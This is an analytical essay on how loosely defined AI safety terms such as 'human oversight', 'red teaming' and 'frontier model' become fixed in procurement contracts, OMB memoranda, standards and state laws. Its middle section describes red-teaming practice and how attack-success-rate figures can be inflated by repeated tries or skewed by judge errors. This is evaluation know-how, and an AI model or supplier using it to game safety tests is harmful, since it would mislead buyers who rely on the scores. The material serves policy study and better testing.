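# How loosely defined AI safety terms become fixed in procurement contracts and technical standards

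## How a loose term becomes binding, and what would count as lock-in

Government purchasing, or public procurement, now includes a good deal of artificial intelligence (AI). The contracts, and the technical standards they rely on, set safety duties in terms such as "evaluation", "human oversight" and "red teaming" (roughly, trying to make a system fail). Officials began writing these terms into binding documents before engineers and lawyers had agreed on what they meant, so a supplier can sometimes meet the duties by doing very little. Lock-in occurs when such a definition or practice persists after a better one is known and available, because changing it takes a lot of money or effort or because nobody is responsible for changing it.

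The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contain a good example of loose terms. The clauses are a template for public bodies that buy AI for sensitive uses, and they become binding only when a buyer and a supplier sign them. The article on human oversight requires the supplier to design the system, with "appropriate" interface tools, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it runs. Those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The concrete measures belong in Annex F, but the clause that makes the annex binding is optional, and the annex contains only a line of instructions for whoever fills it in.

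If the buyer leaves Annex F out, a supplier could deliver a screen with a confidence score, a stop button and a page in the manual about over-reliance, and reasonably argue that it had done its duty. The clauses don't set a number for how often a human overseer must catch a mistake. The supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, but these need only be "appropriate" to the purpose, and the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself.

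A weak clause can matter beyond a single purchase because governments also use contracts to influence how firms behave, and a firm that wants the contract will accept conditions that a legislature might take years to pass. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that American purchasing power had made the federal cybersecurity framework a de facto standard worldwide. Its evidence is a US standards agency's summary of public comments on the agency's own framework, so the claim rests on what commenters said more than on measurement. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) applied the same reasoning to the Defense Department, the federal government's biggest technology buyer. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) is much less optimistic about this approach, because a contract binds only the parties who signed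 it, and they negotiate without the public deliberation that a statute would receive.

The official role of US federal purchasing as a policy tool is changing. The codified *Part 1* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal contracts, lists fulfilling public policy objectives among the purposes of the purchasing system. The guiding principles in the replacement text that agencies now use do not include this purpose.

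### From a word to a duty

A safety term in a strategy paper binds suppliers only once a contract clause repeats it. In US federal purchasing, contracting officers, the officials with authority to sign, usually include a clause because they are instructed to. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from the agency that buys on behalf of much of the government, came with the usual instruction that the contracting officer "must insert" it in solicitations and contracts for AI. The officer doesn't need to know what every word in it means. Under the replacement text in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, an undefined word keeps its common dictionary meaning. For "adequate", that meaning is "enough for the purpose", which doesn't specify how much is enough.

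The FAR Council's four members are the administrator for federal procurement policy and the heads of the Defense Department, GSA and NASA. Amending the FAR normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments. A quicker route is the class deviation, by which an agency head authorises different wording for a whole group of contracts. The Council must approve most deviations specific to one agency, but if it doesn't answer within five business days, the agency may go ahead.

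The current rewrite of the entire FAR shows how quickly this can happen. According to Inside Government Contracts' *From Paper Reform to Practice* (2026), the Council published model text part by part and expected agencies to adopt it by class deviation within 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security told its officers to follow the new Part 1 instead of the codified one. The formal proposals came later, in June and September 2026, with a last set due before the end of the year, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). Still, as of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

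Contracts already in force are harder to change. Unless a rule provides otherwise, a FAR change applies to solicitations issued on or after its effective date. Contracting officers may, at their discretion, add the new text to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means the contractor gets something in return. Under Homeland Security's slightly firmer supplement, *3001.301-71 Effective date*, officers must modify existing contracts when the law requires it and should consider doing so in other cases if feasible. For its master contracts, under which agencies place many separate orders, GSA has required modifications to state that they cover existing orders as well as future ones. In 2019 DoD, GSA, and NASA proposed clauses whose dollar thresholds would rise with inflation in contracts already signed. A price index can supply the new dollar amounts, but there is no comparable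 source for a new meaning of "adequate".

Many AI developers have no contract with the government. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, reached classified military networks partly through a system made by the contractor Palantir. A clause in the main contract binds such a developer only through flow-down, which requires the main contractor to impose the clause on its suppliers. Any later correction must be passed down through the same chain of agreements. Tillipman adds that much of the reporting on military AI deals points to "other transaction" agreements, which lie outside the FAR. The only safeguards in these agreements are those the parties negotiate.

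A contract can also borrow its content by citing an outside document, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The effect depends largely on whether the citation is dated. When the FAR cites a statute, an executive order or a White House budget circular, the citation includes all later amendments unless the text provides otherwise, so whoever amends the cited document also changes the duty. By contrast, federal regulations that incorporate a private technical standard must name a particular edition, and later editions have no force until the agency acts again. OpenAI has said that its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". A dated reference of that kind protects a party who fears that the other side will loosen the rules, but it also excludes later improvements to them.

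The European Union also uses harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a technical standard in support of a law, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in another way that it meets those requirements. The standards bodies can revise the standard whenever their members agree, but the new edition confers no presumption until the Commission cites it, so neither institution can complete a change alone.

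### Vagueness, ambiguity and delegation

A term can be loose in several ways, one of which may not be a defect. A vague term has borderline cases that its text does not settle. For example, the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics lists several kinds of security test and then has the reviewer choose an overall verdict, with "Adequate testing with acceptable gaps" as one option. Everyone understands the phrase, but people will disagree about whether it applies to a vendor who ran four of the tests. The legal comment *Governance as a “Blocker”* makes a related criticism of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which it faults for making undefined criteria such as "model objectivity" primary standards for purchasing.

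An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be clear. After public criticism, OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement to say that the system shall not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". As Tillipman points out, the phrase about laws could limit the ban to what the law already forbids, or it could merely reinforce the ban. The word "intentionally" is also ambiguous. The ban might cover only deliberate monitoring of a person, or it might also cover personal information that turns up as a by-product of a broader task. A numerical threshold would not resolve either ambiguity, so the drafter has to choose a meaning.

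The blank Annex F leaves the details to the buyer, who knows whether the system will sort job applications or read X-rays. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, a commentary on an earlier version of the template, Sanchez-Graells called the human-oversight duty "highly qualified" and noted that the transparency annex left the necessary measures undefined, which left room for technical standards still in preparation. On this reading, the gap allows the parties to use knowledge that did not exist when the template was written. Less reassuringly, the same template also delegates to the supplier, requiring that the risk remaining after all precautions be such that it "is judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". How well delegation works depends on the knowledge and motives of whoever decides, and if nobody fills in an annex, the clause remains vague.

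### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Lawyers have long argued over how much to specify. The economic version of the argument comes from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his usage, a rule sets the content of the law before people act ("drive no faster than 55 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves the content to an adjudicator who judges the conduct afterwards ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Because a technical standard may consist largely of rules in Kaplow's sense, this section uses "open standard" for what he calls a standard.

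Kaplow's central point is that a rule usually costs more to create than an open standard but less to use. Someone must work out the right answer before writing a rule, whereas under an open standard each person who wants to comply, and each adjudicator, must work it out for themselves.

Invented figures can illustrate how the number of contracts affects whether a precise rule or an open standard costs less. Suppose a government spends €400,000 on research to turn "effective oversight" into a rule. In a trial, the operator must catch nine of every ten planted errors and be able to halt the system within five seconds. Checking this costs €5,000 per contract. An open standard that leaves "effective" undefined costs €50,000 to write, but lawyers and experts then spend €40,000 on each contract working out what it requires. For three contracts, the rule costs €415,000 and the open standard €170,000.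 At ten contracts, both cost €450,000. At a hundred, the rule costs €900,000 and the open standard a little over €4 million.

If the technology moves so fast that the government must redo the research every year, then with eight contracts a year the rule costs €440,000 annually and the open standard €320,000, excluding the standard's one-off drafting cost. The rule becomes cheaper only if the government signs at least twelve contracts between rewrites. This is a serious argument for loose wording in a young field, so such wording need not be a sign of carelessness or industry pressure.

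Kaplow also considers conduct, because people who can find out cheaply what the law demands are more likely to comply. If one supplier in five underestimates what "effective" requires, and each misjudgment does €30,000 of harm that a rule would have prevented, the open standard costs another €6,000 per contract on average. In the original example, without annual rewrites, the rule is then cheaper overall from the ninth contract onwards.

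In the model, an adjudicator gives an open-ended standard its content. Procurement often fails to meet this condition, because a clause may never come before an adjudicator. The Commission's template gives the buyer a right to audit once per calendar year or after a substantial modification, but the buyer has to pay for the auditor. If no buyer uses that right, the supplier will decide what "effective" means.

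### Why early wording might stick

The economic historian Paul David and the economist Brian Arthur gave the classic account of lock-in in the 1980s. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought the machines that typists knew, so each decision made the next one easier to predict. Arthur modeled this mechanism as increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In the model, small accidents in the order of adoption can determine which technology wins, and it can be the worse one.

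Contract wording has some of these properties. Suppose a buyer rates a new clause ten points better than the old one on its merits, but each earlier user adds a point to a clause's value because lawyers know how to read it and suppliers know how to price it. Once the old clause has over ten more users than the new one, even this buyer will choose it and add to its lead. Wording in government bonds, a much older form of contract, has persisted in a comparable way.

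The closest evidence for AI comes from US states. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. In a separate set of about 600 state contracts, more than 80% went through a single cooperative programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt without running their own competition. These 600 contracts lasted seven years on average. A gap in the terms one state negotiates can therefore appear in dozens of jurisdictions and remain for most of a decade.

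The paper's percentages need careful reading because they count all provisions equally, and one strong audit clause may achieve more than twenty weak ones. Its account of Michigan is more informative. From 2013 to 2015, the state's automated unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. Michigan replaced it in 2022 under a larger contract with a different supplier. The failure was notorious by then, and the state could have written better terms, but the new contract, like the old one, had no meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits.

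The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a different mechanism, in which the wording may stay fixed while the regulated organisations decide what it means. Her 1992 article, as summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, starts from the US Civil Rights Act, which forbade discrimination without clearly defining it and left employers to work out the meaning and measure their own compliance. Employers responded with policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Human resources professionals spread these from firm to firm until employers that had them were seen as responsible. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) develops the last step, in which judges came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination.

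A similar process is easy to imagine in AI procurement. A supplier meets a duty of "appropriate oversight" with a policy document and a named responsible person, other suppliers copy these measures, and buyers learn to ask for them. But Edelman studied a field with many lawsuits and decades of judicial opinions, whereas in procurement the person who accepts these measures is more likely to be a contracting officer or an auditor than a judge. The process could therefore be faster, since nobody has to persuade a court. It could also be easier to undo, since a new instruction to officers takes weeks, while reversing a line of precedent can take a generation.

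### Why it might not

The requirements set by a loose term can improve without an amendment. If researchers discover in 2028 that overseers stay alert only when somebody plants errors for them to find, "appropriate" measures can include planted errors from then on, even in a contract from 2025. A precise clause would have to be rewritten to reflect the discovery. Suppliers can also tailor their systems to a precise test. Suppose the nine-in-ten test above turns out to favour systems whose planted errors are easy to spot, and that this does €50,000 of harm per contract. Each use of the rule then costs €55,000, compared with €46,000 for the open standard, so the rule is more expensive however many contracts use it.

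The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's keyboard example in 1990. They argued that the evidence for a superior rival layout was poor, so QWERTY may have survived because it was good enough. The same objection applies to contracts. An old clause counts as locked in only if somebody can identify a better one.

Institutions can also set their own texts to expire. Under the overhauled FAR, sections that no statute requires expire four years after they take effect unless the Council renews them. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, has described the version in the proposed rules more mildly, as a comprehensive review with public input at least every four years. Either version would counter the form of lock-in that comes from nobody being responsible, but would not change contracts already signed. A federal contract as long as the average state one would remain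 in force after the rule that produced it had expired.

Both sides of this argument depend on who interprets the loose term after the contract is signed. An independent auditor or an expert buyer can interpret it more strictly as knowledge grows, but a supplier who judges its own work has little reason to do so.

### Four questions for each case

These theories make different predictions about what happens to a term once it is in force, and four questions bring the differences out:

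1. What is the minimum practice, the least a supplier can do and still satisfy the words?
2. Did suppliers in fact settle at that minimum?
3. How long was the revision lag, the time between public evidence that the definition was failing and a changed text that bound anyone?
4. Did the new text reach existing contracts, and did suppliers then behave differently?

Several findings would count against lock-in. If the minimum practice is already sound, there is no weak practice to preserve. If the minimum is poor but most suppliers do far more because customers or insurers insist, the wording is defective but does little damage. The revision lag should be compared with the length of the contracts concerned, since an 18-month delay has different effects when contracts run for one year than when they run for seven. The lag should be measured up to the release of a binding text, because agencies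 can publish guidance and consultations for years without changing any supplier's duties. If a corrected text arrives promptly, applies to existing contracts and changes what suppliers do, the early vagueness was a stage in learning rather than lock-in.

A loose term can also persist without lock-in. Nobody may have found a better one, or the buyer may want it loose. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts is very broad, but officials chose and defended that breadth, so inertia does not explain it. Establishing lock-in requires a better definition that people knew about and could have used, and some sign that they didn't adopt it because of cost or because nobody was in charge.

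The question about conduct is the hardest to answer. Clauses and standards leave dated records, but usually only the supplier and the buyer have seen the record of what the supplier did to satisfy "appropriate". A revised text is therefore weak evidence that practice has improved, and audits, enforcement actions and tests by outsiders deserve more weight where they exist.

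## Red teaming: from a 2023 executive order to purchasing guidance and standards

Between October 2023 and April 2025, the US government defined AI red teaming, told agencies to demand evidence of it from some suppliers, and then withdrew both the definition and the instruction. While the policy lasted, the government strengthened the demand without changing its description of the practice.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's main directive on AI, defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The rest of the definition describes common practice. Such testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. It is "most often" done by dedicated "red teams" that use adversarial methods, meaning they act as an opponent would. The definition lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen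 behaviour and the potential for misuse as examples of what a team might find.

The order's definition requires only organised testing that aims to find flaws, because the rest is qualified by words like "often". Even the adversarial element, which most people would take to be the point of red teaming, appears only in the sentence about what happens "most often". The order doesn't settle whether a developer's own staff may do the testing, how long testers get, or whether they can examine the inside of the model or only the public chat window. The definition doesn't list harms that testers must look for, or require anyone to fix what they find.

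The 2023 executive order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance, 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests. NIST had the same deadline for a companion to its AI risk framework covering generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Developers of the most powerful models, which the order identified by the computing power used in training, also had to report red-team results to the government.

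### Older meanings

Red teaming had an established meaning before anyone applied the term to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions behind a plan. This kind of red team examines a plan and the people who believe in it, and may not need any technology.

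The National Security Agency began using red teams for cybersecurity in the 1980s. Independent evaluators acted as attackers against classified systems and identified weaknesses that the owners had to fix. Later teams also tried to get into buildings and trick employees, and checked whether the defenders noticed.

These traditions rely on some distance between the testers and the people whose work they test. The 2023 definition doesn't require that distance and mentions only collaboration with developers. Collaboration can be useful because developers can give testers access that outsiders wouldn't otherwise get. But the wording doesn't distinguish a developer who helps an outside team from one who tests its own product.

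The term is also ambiguous. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* describes red teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks. The order's examples also include discriminatory answers, which an ordinary user can receive without any hacking. One supplier could therefore test only for break-ins and another only for offensive content, and both could call it red teaming.

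### Two suppliers

Two hypothetical suppliers each want to sell a chat assistant to a benefits agency. The first hires an outside team of ten, including a chemist, a benefits lawyer and native speakers of the languages that claimants use most. They test the model for six weeks, with and without its safety filters. They start from a written list of harms, grade each failure by severity and report it to the engineers. The supplier postpones the release until the team has retested the worst failures.

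The second supplier asks two of its own developers to spend an afternoon typing 40 questions from a spreadsheet into the finished product. They note three bad answers and save the file, and the supplier releases the product the next day.

Both suppliers have met the 2023 wording. The second supplier's afternoon of testing counts as structured because it used a spreadsheet, and its purpose was to find flaws. It also counts as collaboration with the developers, because they did all the work. Either company could truthfully write in its bid that it red-teams its models, although the first spent 300 person-days on the work and the second spent one.

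### From encouragement to requirement

Two OMB memoranda brought the term into purchasing guidance. The first, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, March 2024), encouraged agencies to write risk requirements into generative AI contracts, including a requirement for the results of testing and red teaming. It referred to the executive order for the definition of red teaming.

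In September 2024, OMB's M-24-18 turned the encouragement into a requirement for "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI, which means, roughly, chatbots and similar systems that an agency buys for staff in several offices to use for purposes it can't list in advance. Contracts for these systems had to make the vendor document its tests, its red-teaming results and how it addressed any problems. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis of the conclusions and, "where appropriate, if practicable", to reproduce the results. The memo still defined red teaming by referring to the executive order.

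| | White House, October 2023 | OMB, March 2024 (M-24-10) | OMB, September 2024 (M-24-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force in purchasing | Definition only | Agencies "encouraged" to ask for results | Agencies "must" require results, for general-use generative AI |
| Who tests | "Most often" a dedicated team | Internal or external testers | The vendor, with results from relevant third parties |
| Access and time | Open | Open | Open |
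| Which harms | Examples | Examples | The vendor's own categories, plus others the agency should choose; nine suggested |
| After a finding | Open | Open | The vendor documents the steps it took |

M-24-18 would have helped the agency with the second supplier by requiring documentation, but it would not have made that supplier test more. The supplier could have handed over its spreadsheet with a note saying that it had found three bad answers and adjusted the system. An official who compared the spreadsheet with the other supplier's report would have seen the difference at once. Disclosure can partly substitute for a definition if somebody on the buyer's side reads the documents and can act on them. The provision's heading refers to conducting red teaming, but the operative sentence requires only documentation, so a supplier that had never done any red teaming could argue that it had no results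 to provide.

The nine suggested categories included chemical and nuclear information, privacy, false content and copyright violations. Agencies could also count testing by the US government's AI Safety Institute towards the requirement, but they still had to obtain further documents from the vendor.

HackerOne, which sells security testing by outside hackers, had recommended red teaming to OMB and welcomed its inclusion. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but it had also recommended transparency about methods and a record of the specific harms agencies wanted to avoid, both of which the order's definition lacked.

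By the time OMB issued M-24-18, a fuller description of red teaming was available. In July 2024 NIST had published AI 600-1, the companion document on generative AI that the order commissioned. It describes red teaming as an evolving practice, recommends that testers know the field in which the system will be used, and distinguishes teams of ordinary users from teams of experts. M-24-18 takes its definition of "confabulation", the confident production of false content, from AI 600-1, but still refers to the order for red teaming. NIST's guidance was voluntary and perhaps too wide-ranging to serve as a definition, so this is weak evidence of lock-in, but it does show that an early wording stayed in use after a more informative one was available.

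### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Both memoranda remained in effect for the next 73 days, and they defined red teaming by citing a section of the order that no longer had legal force. Agencies could still apply the definition, but nobody could correct it by amending the order.

On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced both memoranda. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, as JD Supra reported. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced M-24-18, so the instruction on red-teaming results had lasted little more than six months. A footnote in M-25-22's section on scope gives, as an example of work the memorandum doesn't govern, agencies' development of methods of "evaluating or red-teaming AI capabilities" for general use. For individual purchases, OMB recommends that agencies seek demonstrations and tests under realistic conditions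 "where practicable".

The new rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to extensions that agencies grant after that date. They don't reopen other contracts. If an agency had already signed one with a red-teaming clause, the clause would have stayed in force even though the order containing its definition had been revoked.

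Outside government, the definition also outlasted the order's repeal. In 2025 Majumdar and colleagues gave the field a working definition of red teaming as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in controlled environments and with developers' collaboration. This is almost exactly the order's first sentence, with "often" changed to "typically". The passage doesn't mention the order, so people had evidently absorbed the wording.

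OMB removed the federal red-teaming requirement without first correcting the definition, so the revision lag for that requirement has no end date. The episode also doesn't fit the simple picture of lock-in, because a change of administration was enough to remove the requirement, while the loose description, which nobody had to renew, stayed in circulation.

### What critics found

Public criticism of the term began before OMB adopted it. In January 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, examined known exercises in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature. They found that exercises called red teaming differed in what was tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had and what decisions followed, and that the purpose was often vague. They thought red teaming useful as a broad label but argued that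 treating it as a remedy for every risk came close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They also drew up a list of questions for organisers to settle before and after a test.

The survey predates today's models and much of today's testing, so its value is historical. It shows that the definition's main weakness was publicly known about two months before M-24-10 and eight months before M-24-18. It also shows that in early 2024 suppliers had not converged on the minimum or on any other common practice. The term "red teaming" covered a wide range of practices.

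In a position paper with no experiment, Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced red teaming from a critical-thinking exercise to a search for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. The team would include lawyers, managers and experts in the field of use as well as engineers. Testing the model would be one part of the work, and its findings would inform decisions about the whole system. They write that without a process for acting on findings, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

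A benefits agency could learn a lot from such a team. Even a chat assistant that tests well can harm claimants who can't reach a human when it misreads their case, and a test of the model alone would miss that. As contract language, however, the proposal would be harder to check than the 2023 wording. An auditor can verify that testers ran 40 questions, but would struggle to verify that a company had challenged its own assumptions. The perfunctory supplier could hold seven short meetings, one for each stage, and offer the minutes as evidence. The paper also warns that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is less predictable and depends more on the people around it.

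### One model, two scores

Buyers might try to avoid these arguments about process by asking for a number, usually the attack success rate, which measures how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this definition leaves open what to count.

Suppose two teams test the same model with the same 100 requests, all of which it should refuse. Each request has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer on any one try. The first team tries each request once, so it should expect to get two harmful answers and report an attack success rate of 2%.

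The second team tries each request 50 times and counts the request as a success if any answer is harmful. The chance that all 50 tries fail is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36. The team should expect at least one harmful answer for about 64 of the 100 requests, so it reports 64%. Its log contains 5,000 tries, about 100 of them successful, so it too would have reported 2% if it had divided successful tries by total tries.

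The gap depends on how the model's weaknesses are distributed across requests. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, both teams report 2%. A buyer who knows only the single-try rate therefore can't calculate the other rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published study that made such a comparison. It reported success rates of 89% for one technique and 31% for another against the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The higher figure came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the lower from a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

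They then ran their own version on two Llama 2 models, using 100 requests and 49 settings for how the model generates text, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% for all but the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as answers became more varied, because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance on each try, which added up to a large chance over 49 tries. The original study had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable, but much of the effect came from counting a request as a success if any try worked.

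A judge, often another AI model, also has to decide whether each answer was harmful. The expected score is the true success rate times the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share that it wrongly flags. Two systems can therefore score differently even when their true success rates and the judge's overall accuracy are the same. In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but one system scores 60% on average and the other 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60), while for the second system the shares are 76% and 16%.

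The test requests can also be flawed. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The authors found that only one of its ten requests about political activity would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model that answers such questions is scored as unsafe even though it has done nothing wrong.

These findings matter for purchasing because M-24-18 also told agencies to compare the safety of the available products. An agency comparing two vendors' success rates could not have ranked their products without knowing the number of tries, the counting rule, the judge's errors and the test requests. Whether a product met a fixed limit would also depend on the method. If a contract required a success rate below 5%, the model in the example would pass under the first team's method and fail badly under the second's,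 so the supplier would have a strong incentive to choose the first.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, confirm that they are comparing the same quantity across systems, check that the test requests are harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system. They don't extend their criticism to red teaming that produces no score. A team that finds one repeatable way to get dangerous instructions from a model has learned something important, however many tries it took. The 2023 definition suits this kind of search fairly well because it is about finding flaws.

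### Did the loose wording help the practice develop?

A defender of the order could reply that a tighter definition would have been premature. When the order appeared, ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and the largest AI red-teaming exercise to date had taken place that summer, at the DEF CON hacker conference. A detailed rule from 2023 would probably have described people typing questions into a chatbot. Majumdar and colleagues now want tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, because some failures emerge only when agents interact with people or one another. The order's phrase "a structured testing effort" covers such tests without an amendment. And if researchers were still working out how to compare success rates in 2026, an official in 2023 could hardly have prescribed the right measure.

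The standards now in preparation show what specialists think a fuller account of red teaming should contain. The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, registered *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) as a project in April 2025, about 18 months after the order. It is planned as a technical specification, the form they use for subjects that are still developing. Its scope covers terminology, how to choose objectives and risks, how to plan and carry out a test, how to document and report findings, and where red teaming fits in a system's life. Where appropriate, the methods are to follow ISO/IEC 29119, an existing series on software testing. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the entry for the project from the German standards institute DIN, assigns it to a joint group of the international committees for AI and for software engineering.

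Much of that list didn't depend on discoveries about AI. Security testers already agreed on a test's scope in advance, reported their findings and checked repairs, and financial regulators had included similar steps in their tests of banks. The order could have required a written scope, a statement of who did the testing and a response to each finding, while leaving the methods and the choice of harms open. These requirements would not have disadvantaged the thorough supplier. The reply is persuasive about techniques and measurements, which were changing quickly, but it doesn't explain why the definition omitted independence and follow-up.

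A European standard on AI security, ETSI EN 304 223, fills some of these gaps. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the standard requires security tests before release, including tests of how a system responds to misuse and manipulation, and operators are expected to test again before deployment. It encourages independent testing but does not require it. The perfunctory supplier could therefore still use its two developers, but it would have to give them a harder list of questions, and its customer would also have to run tests.

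The international documents differ in whether they contain requirements or only guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a general specification published in November 2025, contains both. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, will also contain requirements and names red teaming as a method of assessment, but it is still in draft and covers only systems that turn text prompts into text. The scope of Part 7, the one document devoted to red teaming, mentions only guidance. Because guidance sets no requirements that a supplier could fail to meet, a buyer that cites Part 7 in a contract will have to state which of its recommendations are compulsory.

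## Frontier model: a loose idea fixed as a number

"Frontier model" refers loosely to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, but most laws on such models identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Officials handled the term in almost the opposite way from red teaming. They made it precise early, before anyone knew how well that number would track what a model can do.

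### From the summit to the statute book

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this covers only models that nobody has released yet. In November, the declaration from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the time, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm.

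Both definitions cover different models as the technology advances. A model that qualifies in November may no longer qualify by spring, even though nobody has changed it. This is harmless in a declaration, but a company that must report its frontier models to the government needs to know which models count, preferably before it pays to train them.

The White House order of October 2023 left red teaming loosely defined but was more exact about models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will fit that definition. As a stopgap, the duty to report to the government applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations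 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. The Commerce Department was to replace these figures with its own technical conditions and update them regularly, but that task ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This is softer than a definition because providers may contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was to follow a year later.

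California's SB 53 returned to a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law has been in force since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The enacted text, which the AI-law database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes in the count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

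New York began with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It also covered smaller models made from these by distillation, which means training on a larger model or its output, if their computing cost over $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. The resulting amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article before it had bound anyone and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

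| | Line (operations) | Later training | Distilled models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Counts towards the "cumulative" total | Commission guidelines add the original model's training | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | Not mentioned | In force since January 2026 |
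| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 and over $100 million | Not mentioned; cost covers the final training run only | Included above $5 million | Replaced before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | Counts | Not mentioned | Takes effect January 2027 |

The White House adopted the figure as a stopgap in a 2023 order. That order is no longer in force, but the figure will soon be law in California and New York. Neither state kept the order's lower threshold for biological models. Both laws cover only models with broad training and general output, so they exclude specialised biological models however much computation their training took.

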